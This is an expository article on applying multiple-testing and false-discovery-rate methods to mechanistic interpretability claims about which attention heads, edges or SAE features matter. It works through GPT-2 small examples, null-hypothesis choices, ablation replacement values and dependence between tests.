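# Statistical error control for claims about which parts of a neural network matter to a behavior

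## Components, behaviors and error rates

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behavior by examining its internal parts. Many of their findings are claims about which parts matter, such as that certain attention heads produce the right name or that a learned feature goes with wrong answers. A model has thousands of parts or more, and they often test many of them in one study, so some will look important by chance. Geneticists and drug developers face the same problem, and they use statistical methods that limit the share of false findings when certain conditions hold. That groundwork is mostly missing for neural networks. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, lists multiple-testing frameworks for interpretability among the things statisticians could still develop.

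### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. The transformer computes these logits using a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later parts of the model take as input.

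GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it because they can test it part by part. Each head or MLP feeds all the later ones through the running total, so the model can be drawn as a graph with an edge for each connection. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges. Other counts differ slightly, depending on how finely a head's inputs are divided. A *component* is any part that a claim may name: a head, a neuron, an MLP layer, an edge, or one of the learned features described below.

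A *behavior* is what the model does on a stated distribution of inputs, measured by a stated score. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

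### Ablation, patching and circuits

To learn which of the 144 heads produce this behavior, researchers use *ablation*. They replace a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with another value and record how the model's output changes. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's usual average output. They instead used the head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

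*Activation patching* takes the replacement activation from a run on a different, matched input. In the setup of Hanna and colleagues, this corrupted prompt has a third name, say "Sally", in place of the second "John", so the model finds Mary and John about equally likely. One runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the activation of a single head, then runs the original prompt with the stored activation in place of the head's own and lets everything downstream recompute. If the logit difference drops sharply, the head was carrying information about which name occurs twice. An edge can be patched in the same way. The input to a later head is a sum of earlier outputs, and one replaces a single term of that sum.

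Ablation experiments are easy to implement incorrectly, and statistical correction cannot repair the resulting errors. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined a common way of zeroing a head, which sets a slice of the attention block's output to zero. The block has already mixed its heads together by then, so the slice contains a contribution from each head. On a copying task, the effects of this intervention barely correlated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

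A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out a behavior. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the indirect object task. Some of its heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. To check the circuit, they ablated all the attention heads outside it, left the MLPs intact, and measured *faithfulness*, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of the full model's performance.

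A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to work with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units out of many. Each unit is called an *SAE feature* and can be studied as a component, just as a head or neuron can. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses an SAE that turns the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one layer into 24,576 features, most of them inactive on any given prompt. Ablating a feature means subtracting its contribution from the residual stream.

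### How automated discovery chooses a circuit

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by hand, working backward from the output. Later methods automate the search, and most begin by giving every component a score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of component $e$ on a prompt $x$ with corrupted version $x'$ as

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

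where $M_e(x)$ is the component's activation on $x$ and $Y$ is the behavior's score when the model runs on $x$ with that activation in place. This is simply the effect of a patch. What a researcher wants to know is $\mu_e$, the mean of $S$ over all prompts of the relevant kind; what a researcher has is the average over a finite sample.

Patching every edge separately means running the model tens of thousands of times. Edge attribution patching instead approximates the scores for all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between the corrupted and the original activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input that the edge feeds. The approximation fails when the gradient is near zero at the original input but the patch would have a large effect. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between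 the two inputs. Whichever scores are used, the last step is to keep the edges above a threshold or the top $n$.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated patching in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, works from the output toward the input. At each node, it replaces the activation along one incoming edge at a time with a corrupted activation and measures how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. If the replacement increases this distance by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Otherwise, it restores the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

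On 50 indirect object prompts, ACDC with a threshold of τ = 0.0575 kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had named. At τ = 0.00398, on a somewhat finer graph, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges, and these touched a number of heads that the hand-made circuit lacks. The extra heads may be errors, or the manual search may have missed them. Conmy and colleagues call them extraneous, but also warn that circuits found by hand probably include surplus edges and omit important ones. The threshold can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it is a cut-off on effect size and has no probability attached.

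Circuit discovery normally produces one circuit, without an error rate. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes most current discovery algorithms as heuristic or approximate, and Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers seldom report uncertainty with their circuits. They also warn of "dead salmon" artifacts, named after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) brought formal tests to the field, but these tests evaluate a circuit that somebody has already proposed.

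### One test, then thousands

A hypothesis test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a precise statement that a component does not matter. For a head, the null might be that the mean patching effect $\mu$ is exactly zero, or that it lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Other definitions of "matter" give other nulls. The researcher then uses the data to compute a *p-value*, which is roughly the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the null is true. Suppose patching a head on 100 independently drawn prompts lowers the logit difference by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is then 0.01, so the average is two standard errors from zero, and the p-value for $\mu = 0$ is just under 0.05.

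A p-value $P$ is valid if, under every distribution that the null allows, $\mathbb{P}(P \le c) \le c$ for all $c$ between 0 and 1 (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). A test that rejects the null whenever $P \le 0.05$ will therefore reject a true null at most 5% of the time. A rejection is called a discovery, and it is a false discovery if the null is true. Failing to reject the null does not justify any claim, including that the head doesn't matter. A procedure's *power* is how often it reports a component that does matter.

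If all 144 heads are tested at the 0.05 level and none of them matters, the expected number of false discoveries is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. For an SAE with 32,768 features, it is about 1,640. These averages hold even if the tests depend on each other, but the chance of at least one false discovery changes with the dependence. If the tests are independent, that chance is $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or more than 99.9%, but tests of heads that share a residual stream are unlikely to be independent. In the most extreme case, all 144 p-values are always equal, so a study has a 95% chance of no false discoveries and a 5% chance of 144, which still averages 7.2.

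The strictest common safeguard limits the *family-wise error rate* (FWER), the probability that an analysis reports at least one false discovery. Bonferroni's method does this by testing each of the 144 heads at 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, and needs no assumption about dependence between the tests. This reduces power, since a head with a real but modest effect may never reach so low a p-value, and the threshold gets stricter with every component added to the search.

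Even strict error control applies only to the null hypothesis being tested. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for SAE features that are more or less active when GPT-2 small gets an indirect object prompt wrong. After correction with Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni's, 146 of the 24,576 features were significant. The strongest, which carries a label about cryptographic keys, was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, and ablating the feature reduced the number of correct answers from three to two. The null hypothesis was that the feature is equally active, on average, in failures and successes. Rejecting it may well have been right, but the feature still does not explain the failures.

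### The false discovery rate

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient standard, suited to screening, where a few false leads among many good ones are tolerable. Let $R$ be the number of components that an analysis reports and $V$ the number of those whose null hypotheses are true. The *false discovery proportion* (FDP) is $V/R$, or 0 if the analysis reports nothing. $V$ is unknown in a real analysis, and so is the FDP. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the whole analysis.

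The FDR is defined as the average FDP because no procedure that ever reports a component can keep the FDP low every time. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that if every null is true, reporting even one component makes the FDP 1. In that case the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise the FDR is equal or smaller, so controlling it instead of the FWER can give more power.

The FDR is an average over repetitions of a study, so a single list can contain a larger share of false findings than the FDR suggests. The following example is adapted from *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (Basu, Saretto and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a study of GPT-2 small is repeated many times with fresh prompts. In half of the repetitions the procedure reports 20 heads, four of them false, and in the other half it reports nothing. The FDP is 0.2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the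 FDR is 0.1, as intended, but every non-empty list is 20% false. A procedure that returns a perfect list nine times in ten and a wholly false one the tenth time also has an FDR of 0.1.

Less contrived cases behave similarly. Basu and colleagues simulated 5,000 repetitions of a study with 5,000 tests, about a fifth of them real effects, using a procedure set to control the FDR at 0.1. In roughly half of the repetitions, more than 10% of the discoveries were false. They add that the FDP tends to vary more across repetitions when real effects are rare and weak or when the tests depend strongly on one another. A reader who wants assurance about a particular list of discoveries needs a different guarantee, such as the one in Lehmann and Romano's *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (2005), under which the probability that the FDP exceeds a chosen limit is at most a chosen small value.

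The claim "these 20 heads matter, FDR at most 10%", made about the indirect object task, is valid only if several conditions hold. Each of the 144 heads needs a null hypothesis that is either true or false of GPT-2 small, and rejecting it must mean that the head matters in the sense readers understand. The FDR is an expected value, so it also needs a source of randomness. Because the weights are fixed and the same prompt always gives the same logits, Méloux and colleagues use the random draw of prompts and their corrupted versions. The p-values, or whatever replaces them, must be valid under that draw, and there must be a proof that the procedure controls the FDR given the dependence between heads. The 20 heads must also be the list that the procedure returned, using prompts, a score and an error level that the researcher fixed before looking at the results.

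## What it means for a component to matter

The null hypothesis affects how much a reader can learn about GPT-2 small from a list of 20 heads with an FDR of 10%. At least five different null hypotheses could express "this component does not matter", and a component can satisfy one while violating another.

In the table, $M_e$ is the activation of component $e$ on a randomly drawn prompt, $M_{-e}$ stands for the activations of all other components, and $L$ is the prompt's label, such as positive or negative sentiment. $Y$ is the outcome, here the behavior's score, and $\mu_e$ is again the mean effect of a patch. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

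| Name | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association null | $M_e \perp L$ | The activation carries information about the label |
| Conditional null | $M_e \perp Y \mid M_{-e}$ | The activation carries information about the outcome that the other components lack |
| Zero-effect null | $\mu_e = 0$ | A stated intervention on the component changes the score on average |
| Reference null | $\lvert\mu_e\rvert \le \lvert\mu_r\rvert$ | The intervention has a larger average effect here than on a reference component $r$ |
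| Margin null | $\lvert\mu_e\rvert \le \delta$ | The average effect is larger than a margin $\delta$ fixed in advance |

### Encoded and used

Researchers usually test the association null with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the label from activations. If the probe beats chance on new prompts, the activations contain information about the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the model may not depend on this information, which may be left over from earlier processing.

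Suppose an SAE feature is active on positive film reviews and inactive on negative ones, but no later layer responds to it. The association null is false, and a test will reject it given enough reviews. Ablating the feature leaves every logit unchanged, so the zero-effect null is exactly true. Anyone who concludes from the association that the feature matters for the model's verdict on a review is wrong, even though the test's rejection was correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists such mismatches between the quantity measured and the claim as one of four ways in which interpretability fails. In its demonstration, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the activations of BERT, an older language model, even though the network's weights were random and it had never learned to do anything with sentiment.

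Trained models give less clear-cut results. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions wrongly and examined a probe for truth at one of its layers. They ranked 16,384 SAE features twice, once by how closely each aligns with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to that feature. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, compared with between two and three expected by chance. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. When they ranked the features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the features that ranked high only for the probe were weaker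 but still had some effect.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, activations at the objects' positions encoded the count well, but patching them had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching activations at the same positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

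The null hypothesis that ablating a probe's direction has zero effect on performance can be true even when the model relies heavily on the information that direction carries. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ablated such directions in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. A new probe trained after the ablation recovered the original accuracy, since the same information was available along other directions. Ablating one direction lowered the models' performance by at most 4.9% on two of the tasks. Jiang then removed directions one after another until probes fell to chance or 100 directions had been removed. This eliminated between 78% and 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing equally many random directions eliminated under 4%. In one training run, however, removing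 23 directions left a probe near chance without lowering the model's performance, so that model did not need the linearly readable information.

The conditional null is meant to separate a component from its neighbors. Hundreds of components may correlate with sentiment just because they share a residual stream, and conditioning on the others removes the correlations they can account for. The null still concerns information, not the effects of intervening. Inside a network, the test also tends to fail because internal values are often deterministically related, as Li and Janson (2024) observe in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Once the other values are known, there may be nothing left to test.

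### The average effect of an intervention

The zero-effect null comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied it to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. The part that passes through component $e$ is its *natural indirect effect*. For one prompt $x$ and its altered version $x'$, this effect equals the patching score from the previous section, $\mathrm{NIE}_e(x,x') = S(e,x,x')$. Under the null, its average over inputs, $\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{NIE}_e(x,x')]$, is zero.

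Vig and colleagues used this to study gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 puts a probability of about 3.1% on "he" and 22.4% on "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through a neuron, they kept the prompt about the nurse, set the neuron to its value from the prompt about the man, and recomputed the ratio.

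They averaged the relative change in the ratio, $Y(x, M_e(x'))/Y(x, M_e(x)) - 1$, because the ratio varied so much between prompts. This gives a different null from the one above. If a patch raises the score from 0.1 to 0.2 on one prompt and lowers it from 1.0 to 0.9 on another, the differences average zero, but the relative changes are +100% and −10%, which average +45%. A claim that a neuron has "no average effect" is therefore incomplete unless it states the scale on which the effect was averaged.

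Large effects can also cancel out in an average. For example, a head might always favor whichever name comes first in the sentence. On the indirect object task, this helps when the right answer is the first name and hurts when it is the second. If ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and raises it by 1 on the other half, then $\mu_e = 0$. The zero-effect null is therefore true, even though the head changes the logit difference on every prompt and the average *size* of its effect, $\mathbb{E}\,|\mathrm{NIE}_e|$, is 1.

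Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measured this with a cancellation ratio, which is one minus the ratio of the summed effect's size to the sum of the individual effects' sizes. It is 0 for a component whose effect always has the same sign and 1 for the head just described. They report that cancellation across prompts is frequent, so they average the sizes of effects when estimating which components are important. But when Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for the edges of GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, which would mean that most effects keep the same sign.

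Testing whether the average size of the effect is zero doesn't solve the problem. Sizes are never negative, so their average is zero only if the component has no effect on any prompt. Because GPT-2 small is deterministic, a single prompt on which the output changes is enough to disprove this null hypothesis.

### Why exact zeros are rare

More generally, the zero-effect null is almost never true. A head's output reaches nearly every later head and MLP, and nothing in training pushes that influence to be exactly zero. Replacing the head's output will therefore usually shift the logits at least slightly, and the average shift over a distribution of prompts would be exactly zero only by coincidence or because of some symmetry in how the prompts were built.

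With enough prompts, a test will detect any nonzero average effect $\mu_e$. The test statistic is roughly $\sqrt{n}\,\mu_e/\sigma_e$, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the effect. For example, a head might contribute an average of 0.001 to GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On 100 prompts, the statistic is about 0.1 and the test does not detect the effect. On 100,000 prompts, the statistic is about 3.2 and the p-value is below 0.002, although the head accounts for only 0.03% of the behavior.

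Many edges would need far fewer prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, as Méloux and colleagues often found, the test statistic for $n$ prompts is about $2\sqrt{n}$, whatever the size of the mean. Twenty prompts would then typically be enough to reject the null, even with a Bonferroni correction for all 32,491 edges.

An FDR guarantee is uninformative when no null hypothesis is true. A false discovery requires a true null, so any procedure would have an FDR of zero, even one that reports all 144 heads. The number of heads reported would mostly reflect how many prompts the researcher used.

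Some effects are exactly zero. A last-layer head's output at an earlier position cannot reach the prediction at the final position, so it has no effect on that prediction. Exact zeros are more common among SAE features, because a feature that is inactive on every prompt in the study contributes nothing for an ablation to remove. On a narrow task, this may be true of a large share of an SAE's features. Testing the null hypothesis of zero effect is therefore more informative for SAE features than for heads, although it mainly separates features that are active on at least one prompt from those that never are.

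### Signs and margins

One reply is to control errors of sign instead of testing whether each effect is exactly zero. The researcher reports a direction for each head, such as "this head raises the logit difference", and a report is false if the true average has the opposite sign. Such errors are possible even when no effect is exactly zero. If $\mu_e$ is barely positive, a researcher using a two-sided test at the 0.05 level will report it as negative almost 2.5% of the time. The researcher can then define an error rate as the expected share of reported directions that are wrong.

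The direction of an effect is often worth knowing. Vig and colleagues found that many heads in GPT-2 reduce the gender effect instead of adding to it, and a list based only on the size of effects would mix both kinds. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' ablations, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", so a single direction describes nearly every case. But for the head that favors the first name, the sign of the average depends on small imbalances in the prompts. Sign control also doesn't exclude the head that contributes 0.001, because a large study will get its direction right.

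A test needs a margin to exclude trivial effects. With $\delta = 0.1$ on the indirect object task, the test rejects only if the estimate falls outside −0.1 to 0.1 by more than sampling error could explain. A head with a true effect of 0.02 will not be reported merely because the study is large. The margin also reduces power. Suppose a head has an average effect of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.5. On 100 prompts, the estimate is three standard errors from zero but only one from the margin. About 1,000 prompts are needed to put the estimate three standard errors beyond the margin.

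A margin also lets researchers show that a component does *not* matter much, which no test of an exact zero can do. The null hypothesis becomes $|\mu_e| \ge \delta$, and rejecting it means concluding that the effect is smaller than δ. Kramár and colleagues use this kind of test to check for important components that a fast approximate search has missed. They patch random subsets of the remaining components, compare runs that include a given component with runs that leave it out, and test whether its effect could be as large as a threshold θ. They then use the largest p-value over all components to look for a θ at which they can rule out an effect of that size for every component.

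Researchers still have to justify the margin on non-statistical grounds, though. A margin of 0.1 is about 3% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, and it's not obvious why 3% should count as mattering when 2% does not. The choice matters as much as the choice of ACDC's threshold. A margin has the advantage that it can come with a proven error rate, but changing it still changes the circuit. Researchers could tie the margin to something a user would notice, such as the shift needed to change the model's answer on a given share of prompts.

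Even a well-chosen margin applies to one component at a time. Thirty heads with effects of 0.09 each would all fall below a margin of 0.1, but if their effects add up, together they would supply 2.7 of the 3.56. Effects don't always add, though Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of GPT-2's heads summed to within about 11% of the effect of patching all the heads together. Finding that no single head exceeds the margin is therefore weak evidence that the heads are unimportant as a group.

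### Comparison with other components

With the reference null, researchers judge a component's effect against a chosen comparison rather than a chosen number. Huang selected the five heads of GPT-2 small whose ablation most reduced the log-probability of the right word on half of the copying prompts, then measured their effect on the other half, where it averaged 0.412. In 1,000 random draws of five heads, the average was 0.029, with 90% of draws between −0.033 and 0.113, and no draw had as large an average effect as the selected five. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the selected heads gave a similar result.

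The p-value of 0.001 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang found that both halves ranked the 144 heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.974). When a ranking is that stable, its top five heads will beat nearly any random five, even if every effect is tiny. The difference between 0.412 and 0.029 is better evidence. Comparing single heads with all the heads in the model makes the problem clearer. Each head's p-value is its rank divided by 144, so seven heads fall below 0.05 in any 144-head model on any task, and none can reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00035.

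Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not show that the heads are specialized for the task. Huang also ablated the five heads on arithmetic problems and tested whether their effect on copying minus their effect on arithmetic was larger than the same difference for random heads. The p-value was 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repetition.

Comparison with a reference can nevertheless show that a claim rests only on association. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Some of its heads have attention patterns that match known relations between genes. Removing up to 50 of those heads caused no significant loss of performance, but removing random heads did. Choosing the reference also takes judgment. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery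 in Attention Heads* (2026) draws its random sets only from heads outside the proposed circuit, and comparisons with whole random circuits raise similar questions.

### The replacement value

Every null hypothesis about a component's effect also depends on what the researcher replaces the component's output with. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over some set of prompts and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt and later layers rely on it, the zero-effect null is false for zero ablation and exactly true for mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the head supplies a constant that the model needs but carries no information about the prompt.

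Patching from a matched prompt narrows the question further. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The key" and patching in activations from "The keys". Only components sensitive to singular versus plural will show an effect, so the method is precise but misses other components that the task requires. Zero and mean ablation catch more of these, but they also pick up components whose removal does damage for unrelated reasons.

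The choice of replacement value can change a result greatly. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping a set of components and replacing everything else preserved 33% of a model's predictions when the replacement was zero and 3% when it came from other inputs. Replacing the same components and keeping the rest gave results that varied less, by seven points. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by their individual ablation effects to find backup heads, which take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 when heads were replaced with zeros and 0.753 when they were replaced with means.

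Li and Janson trace such differences to two effects of replacing a value, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing occurs when the new value causes errors in later layers, either by making the prompt look like another one or by creating a combination of signals that never arose in training. It can lead to a rejection even if the lost information was of little use. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least harm on average. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do better, because the expected loss from a random value is an average of the losses from constants, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that average.

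On the indirect object task, this optimal ablation produced an average loss of 0.0035 per component, compared with 0.0584 for zeros, 0.0405 for means and 0.0296 for matched prompts. Much of what the common methods measure may therefore be spoofing. Researchers must fit the optimal constant to data, however, and fitting and testing on the same prompts would make the effect look too small. They also have to choose the margin and the replacement value together, because a margin of 0.01 is well below the average component's effect under zero ablation but well above it under optimal ablation.

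## False discovery rate control with p-values from ablations

The most direct way to attach an error rate to a list of heads is to compute a p-value for each head and apply a standard multiple-testing procedure. For GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, the researcher first fixes the score, the replacement value and the error level, then draws $n$ prompts and runs the model 145 times on each, once intact and once with each of the 144 heads ablated in turn. Let $D_{e,i}$ be the change in the logit difference that ablating head $e$ causes on prompt $i$, and let $\bar D_e$ and $s_e$ be the mean and standard deviation of these changes across prompts. Comparing $\sqrt{n}\,\bar D_e/s_e$ with a t distribution gives a p-value for the zero-effect null. A margin null requires a different formula for the p-value, but the later steps are the same.

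### Four procedures applied to one list

Let $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$ be the sorted p-values, with $m = 144$. Bonferroni's method reports each head whose p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value, compares the $k$-th smallest with $\alpha/(m-k+1)$, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold, reporting the heads before it. Because these thresholds are never below $\alpha/m$, Holm's method reports at least as many heads as Bonferroni's, and it still keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\alpha$.

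To prove this, suppose $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. Before its first false rejection, Holm's method has rejected at most $m - m_0$ null hypotheses, so its threshold for that rejection is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false discovery can therefore occur only if at least one of the $m_0$ true nulls has a p-value of $\alpha/m_0$ or less. The probability of that is at most $\alpha$, however the tests depend on each other.

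The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$, where $q$ is the chosen FDR, and reports the $k$ heads with the smallest p-values. At most about $mu$ true nulls should fall below a cut-off of $u$ by chance. If $k$ heads fall below it, the false share is roughly $mu/k$, and BH picks the longest list for which this estimate is no more than $q$. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) does the same with a stricter threshold, $kq/(m\,c(m))$, where $c(m) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, or about 5.55 for 144 tests.

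The table applies all four at a level of 0.05 to invented p-values for the ten heads with the strongest evidence. Its numbers are in thousandths, so 0.30 means 0.0003. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.347 in every row, and none of the other 134 heads meets any threshold.

| Head | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold | BY threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.063 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.350 | 0.694 | 0.125 |
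| C | 0.12 | 0.352 | 1.042 | 0.188 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.355 | 1.389 | 0.250 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.357 | 1.736 | 0.313 |
| F | 1.10 | 0.360 | 2.083 | 0.375 |
| G | 2.60 | 0.362 | 2.431 | 0.438 |
| H | 2.70 | 0.365 | 2.778 | 0.500 |
| I | 4.10 | 0.368 | 3.125 | 0.563 |
| J | 7.00 | 0.370 | 3.472 | 0.626 |

Bonferroni's method selects heads A to D. Holm's method adds E, which narrowly misses Bonferroni's threshold. BH selects A to H. Head G misses its own BH threshold, but H meets the next one, and BH selects every head up to the last one that meets its threshold.

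BY reports only A to C, fewer heads than Bonferroni's method does, even though the FDR is the more lenient standard. BY's $k$-th threshold is $k/5.55$ times Bonferroni's, so it is looser only from the sixth head on. On a task where few heads have strong effects, a researcher who can't justify BH's assumptions may get a longer list from Holm's method, along with a stronger guarantee.

### Dependence between heads

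Unlike Bonferroni's and Holm's methods, BH needs a condition on how the p-values depend on each other. *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (2025) gives the two usual ones, mutual independence and positive regression dependence. The second requires that, for every true null $e$ and every set $A$ of p-value lists that contains all lists with larger entries than any of its members,

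$$\mathbb{P}\big((p_1,\dots,p_m) \in A \mid p_e = u\big)$$

never decreases as $u$ grows. Roughly, a higher p-value for a true null must not make high p-values elsewhere less likely. For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, it is enough that each true null's statistic has no negative correlation with any other statistic.

Ablation effects measured on the same prompts are not independent, since every head's effect on a prompt comes from the same text and passes through the same later layers. Positive dependence is also doubtful, because some heads counteract others. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) studied how Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 64 layers, moves information such as the language of a passage to the position where it must answer. Patching one head in layer 39 from a run on a passage in another language pushed the model's internal state towards that language,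 while patching the neighboring head pushed it away about twice as strongly.

If both kinds of effect grow on prompts where the model is confident, the two heads' effects will be negatively correlated. The condition only restricts correlations that involve a true null, but the head that always favors the first name would be a true null, and it could easily correlate positively with some heads and negatively with the rest. P-values from two-sided tests can also violate the condition, even when all the correlations are positive.

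These questions do not arise for BY because its proof allows any dependence among the p-values. The same proof implies that BH at level $q$ has an FDR of at most $q\,c(m)$, which is 28% for 144 heads at $q = 0.05$. Only contrived patterns of dependence are known to come near that limit, so BH may well keep the FDR within 5% for ablation effects, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Neuroscientists have also had to choose between BH and BY. *Benchmarking Brain Connectivity Graph Inference* (2025) notes that BH is regularly used for correlations between brain regions, although its conditions are not obviously met. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses BY to test 6,320 possible connections among 80 biological neurons. With that many tests, the factor $c(m)$ is about 9.3, and the paper loosens the FDR level to 0.1, partly because its analysis is exploratory.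 The factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so it is still only about 11 for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges.

All four procedures also assume a fixed list of null hypotheses. Ablating each head separately in an otherwise intact model satisfies this assumption, but ACDC violates it because whether it keeps an edge depends on which edges it has already removed, so the null hypotheses depend on the data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a similar situation in algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. These algorithms run hundreds or thousands of tests in one search, mostly without correction, because their users treat the significance level as a tuning parameter. The survey recommends BY for users who want explicit error control and cites several graph searches with FDR control built in.

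### Prompts from one template

The t-test treats the $n$ prompts as independent draws, but two prompts from the same one of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates are likely to give similar effects. Suppose each template supplies $b$ prompts and effects within a template have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D_e) = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (b-1)\rho\big).$$

With 150 prompts, ten per template, and $\rho = 0.3$, the variance is 3.7 times what the t-test assumes, so the prompts carry about as much information as 41 independent ones. Head D in the table has a p-value of 0.0003, which puts its average effect 3.6 standard errors from zero. With the correct standard error, the effect is only 1.9 standard errors from zero, and the p-value rises above 0.05. Generating 1,500 prompts from the same templates would raise the equivalent number of independent prompts only to about 49,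 and generating more could never raise it above 50.

BH, BY and Holm's method can't correct this because they assume each p-value is valid. A simple remedy is to average each head's effects within a template and run the test on the 15 averages. Another is to resample whole groups of related prompts. Mazaheri computes confidence intervals by resampling passages, since each passage appears in five prompts with different questions.

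A researcher may instead treat the 15 templates as fixed and only the names and objects as random. The original p-values are then valid, but only for claims about sentences built from those templates. Testing whether a head matters for indirect objects in general would require sampling other templates.

Patching adds a second random draw, the choice of the donor prompt that supplies the replacement activation. In a task about tracking objects as they change places, Mazaheri patched 42 components under four random assignments of donor prompts and applied BH at 0.05 each time. The four lists of significant components had 21, 19, 15 and 23 entries, and only 14 components were on all four. Ten of the 12 components on only some lists were single heads with very small effects.

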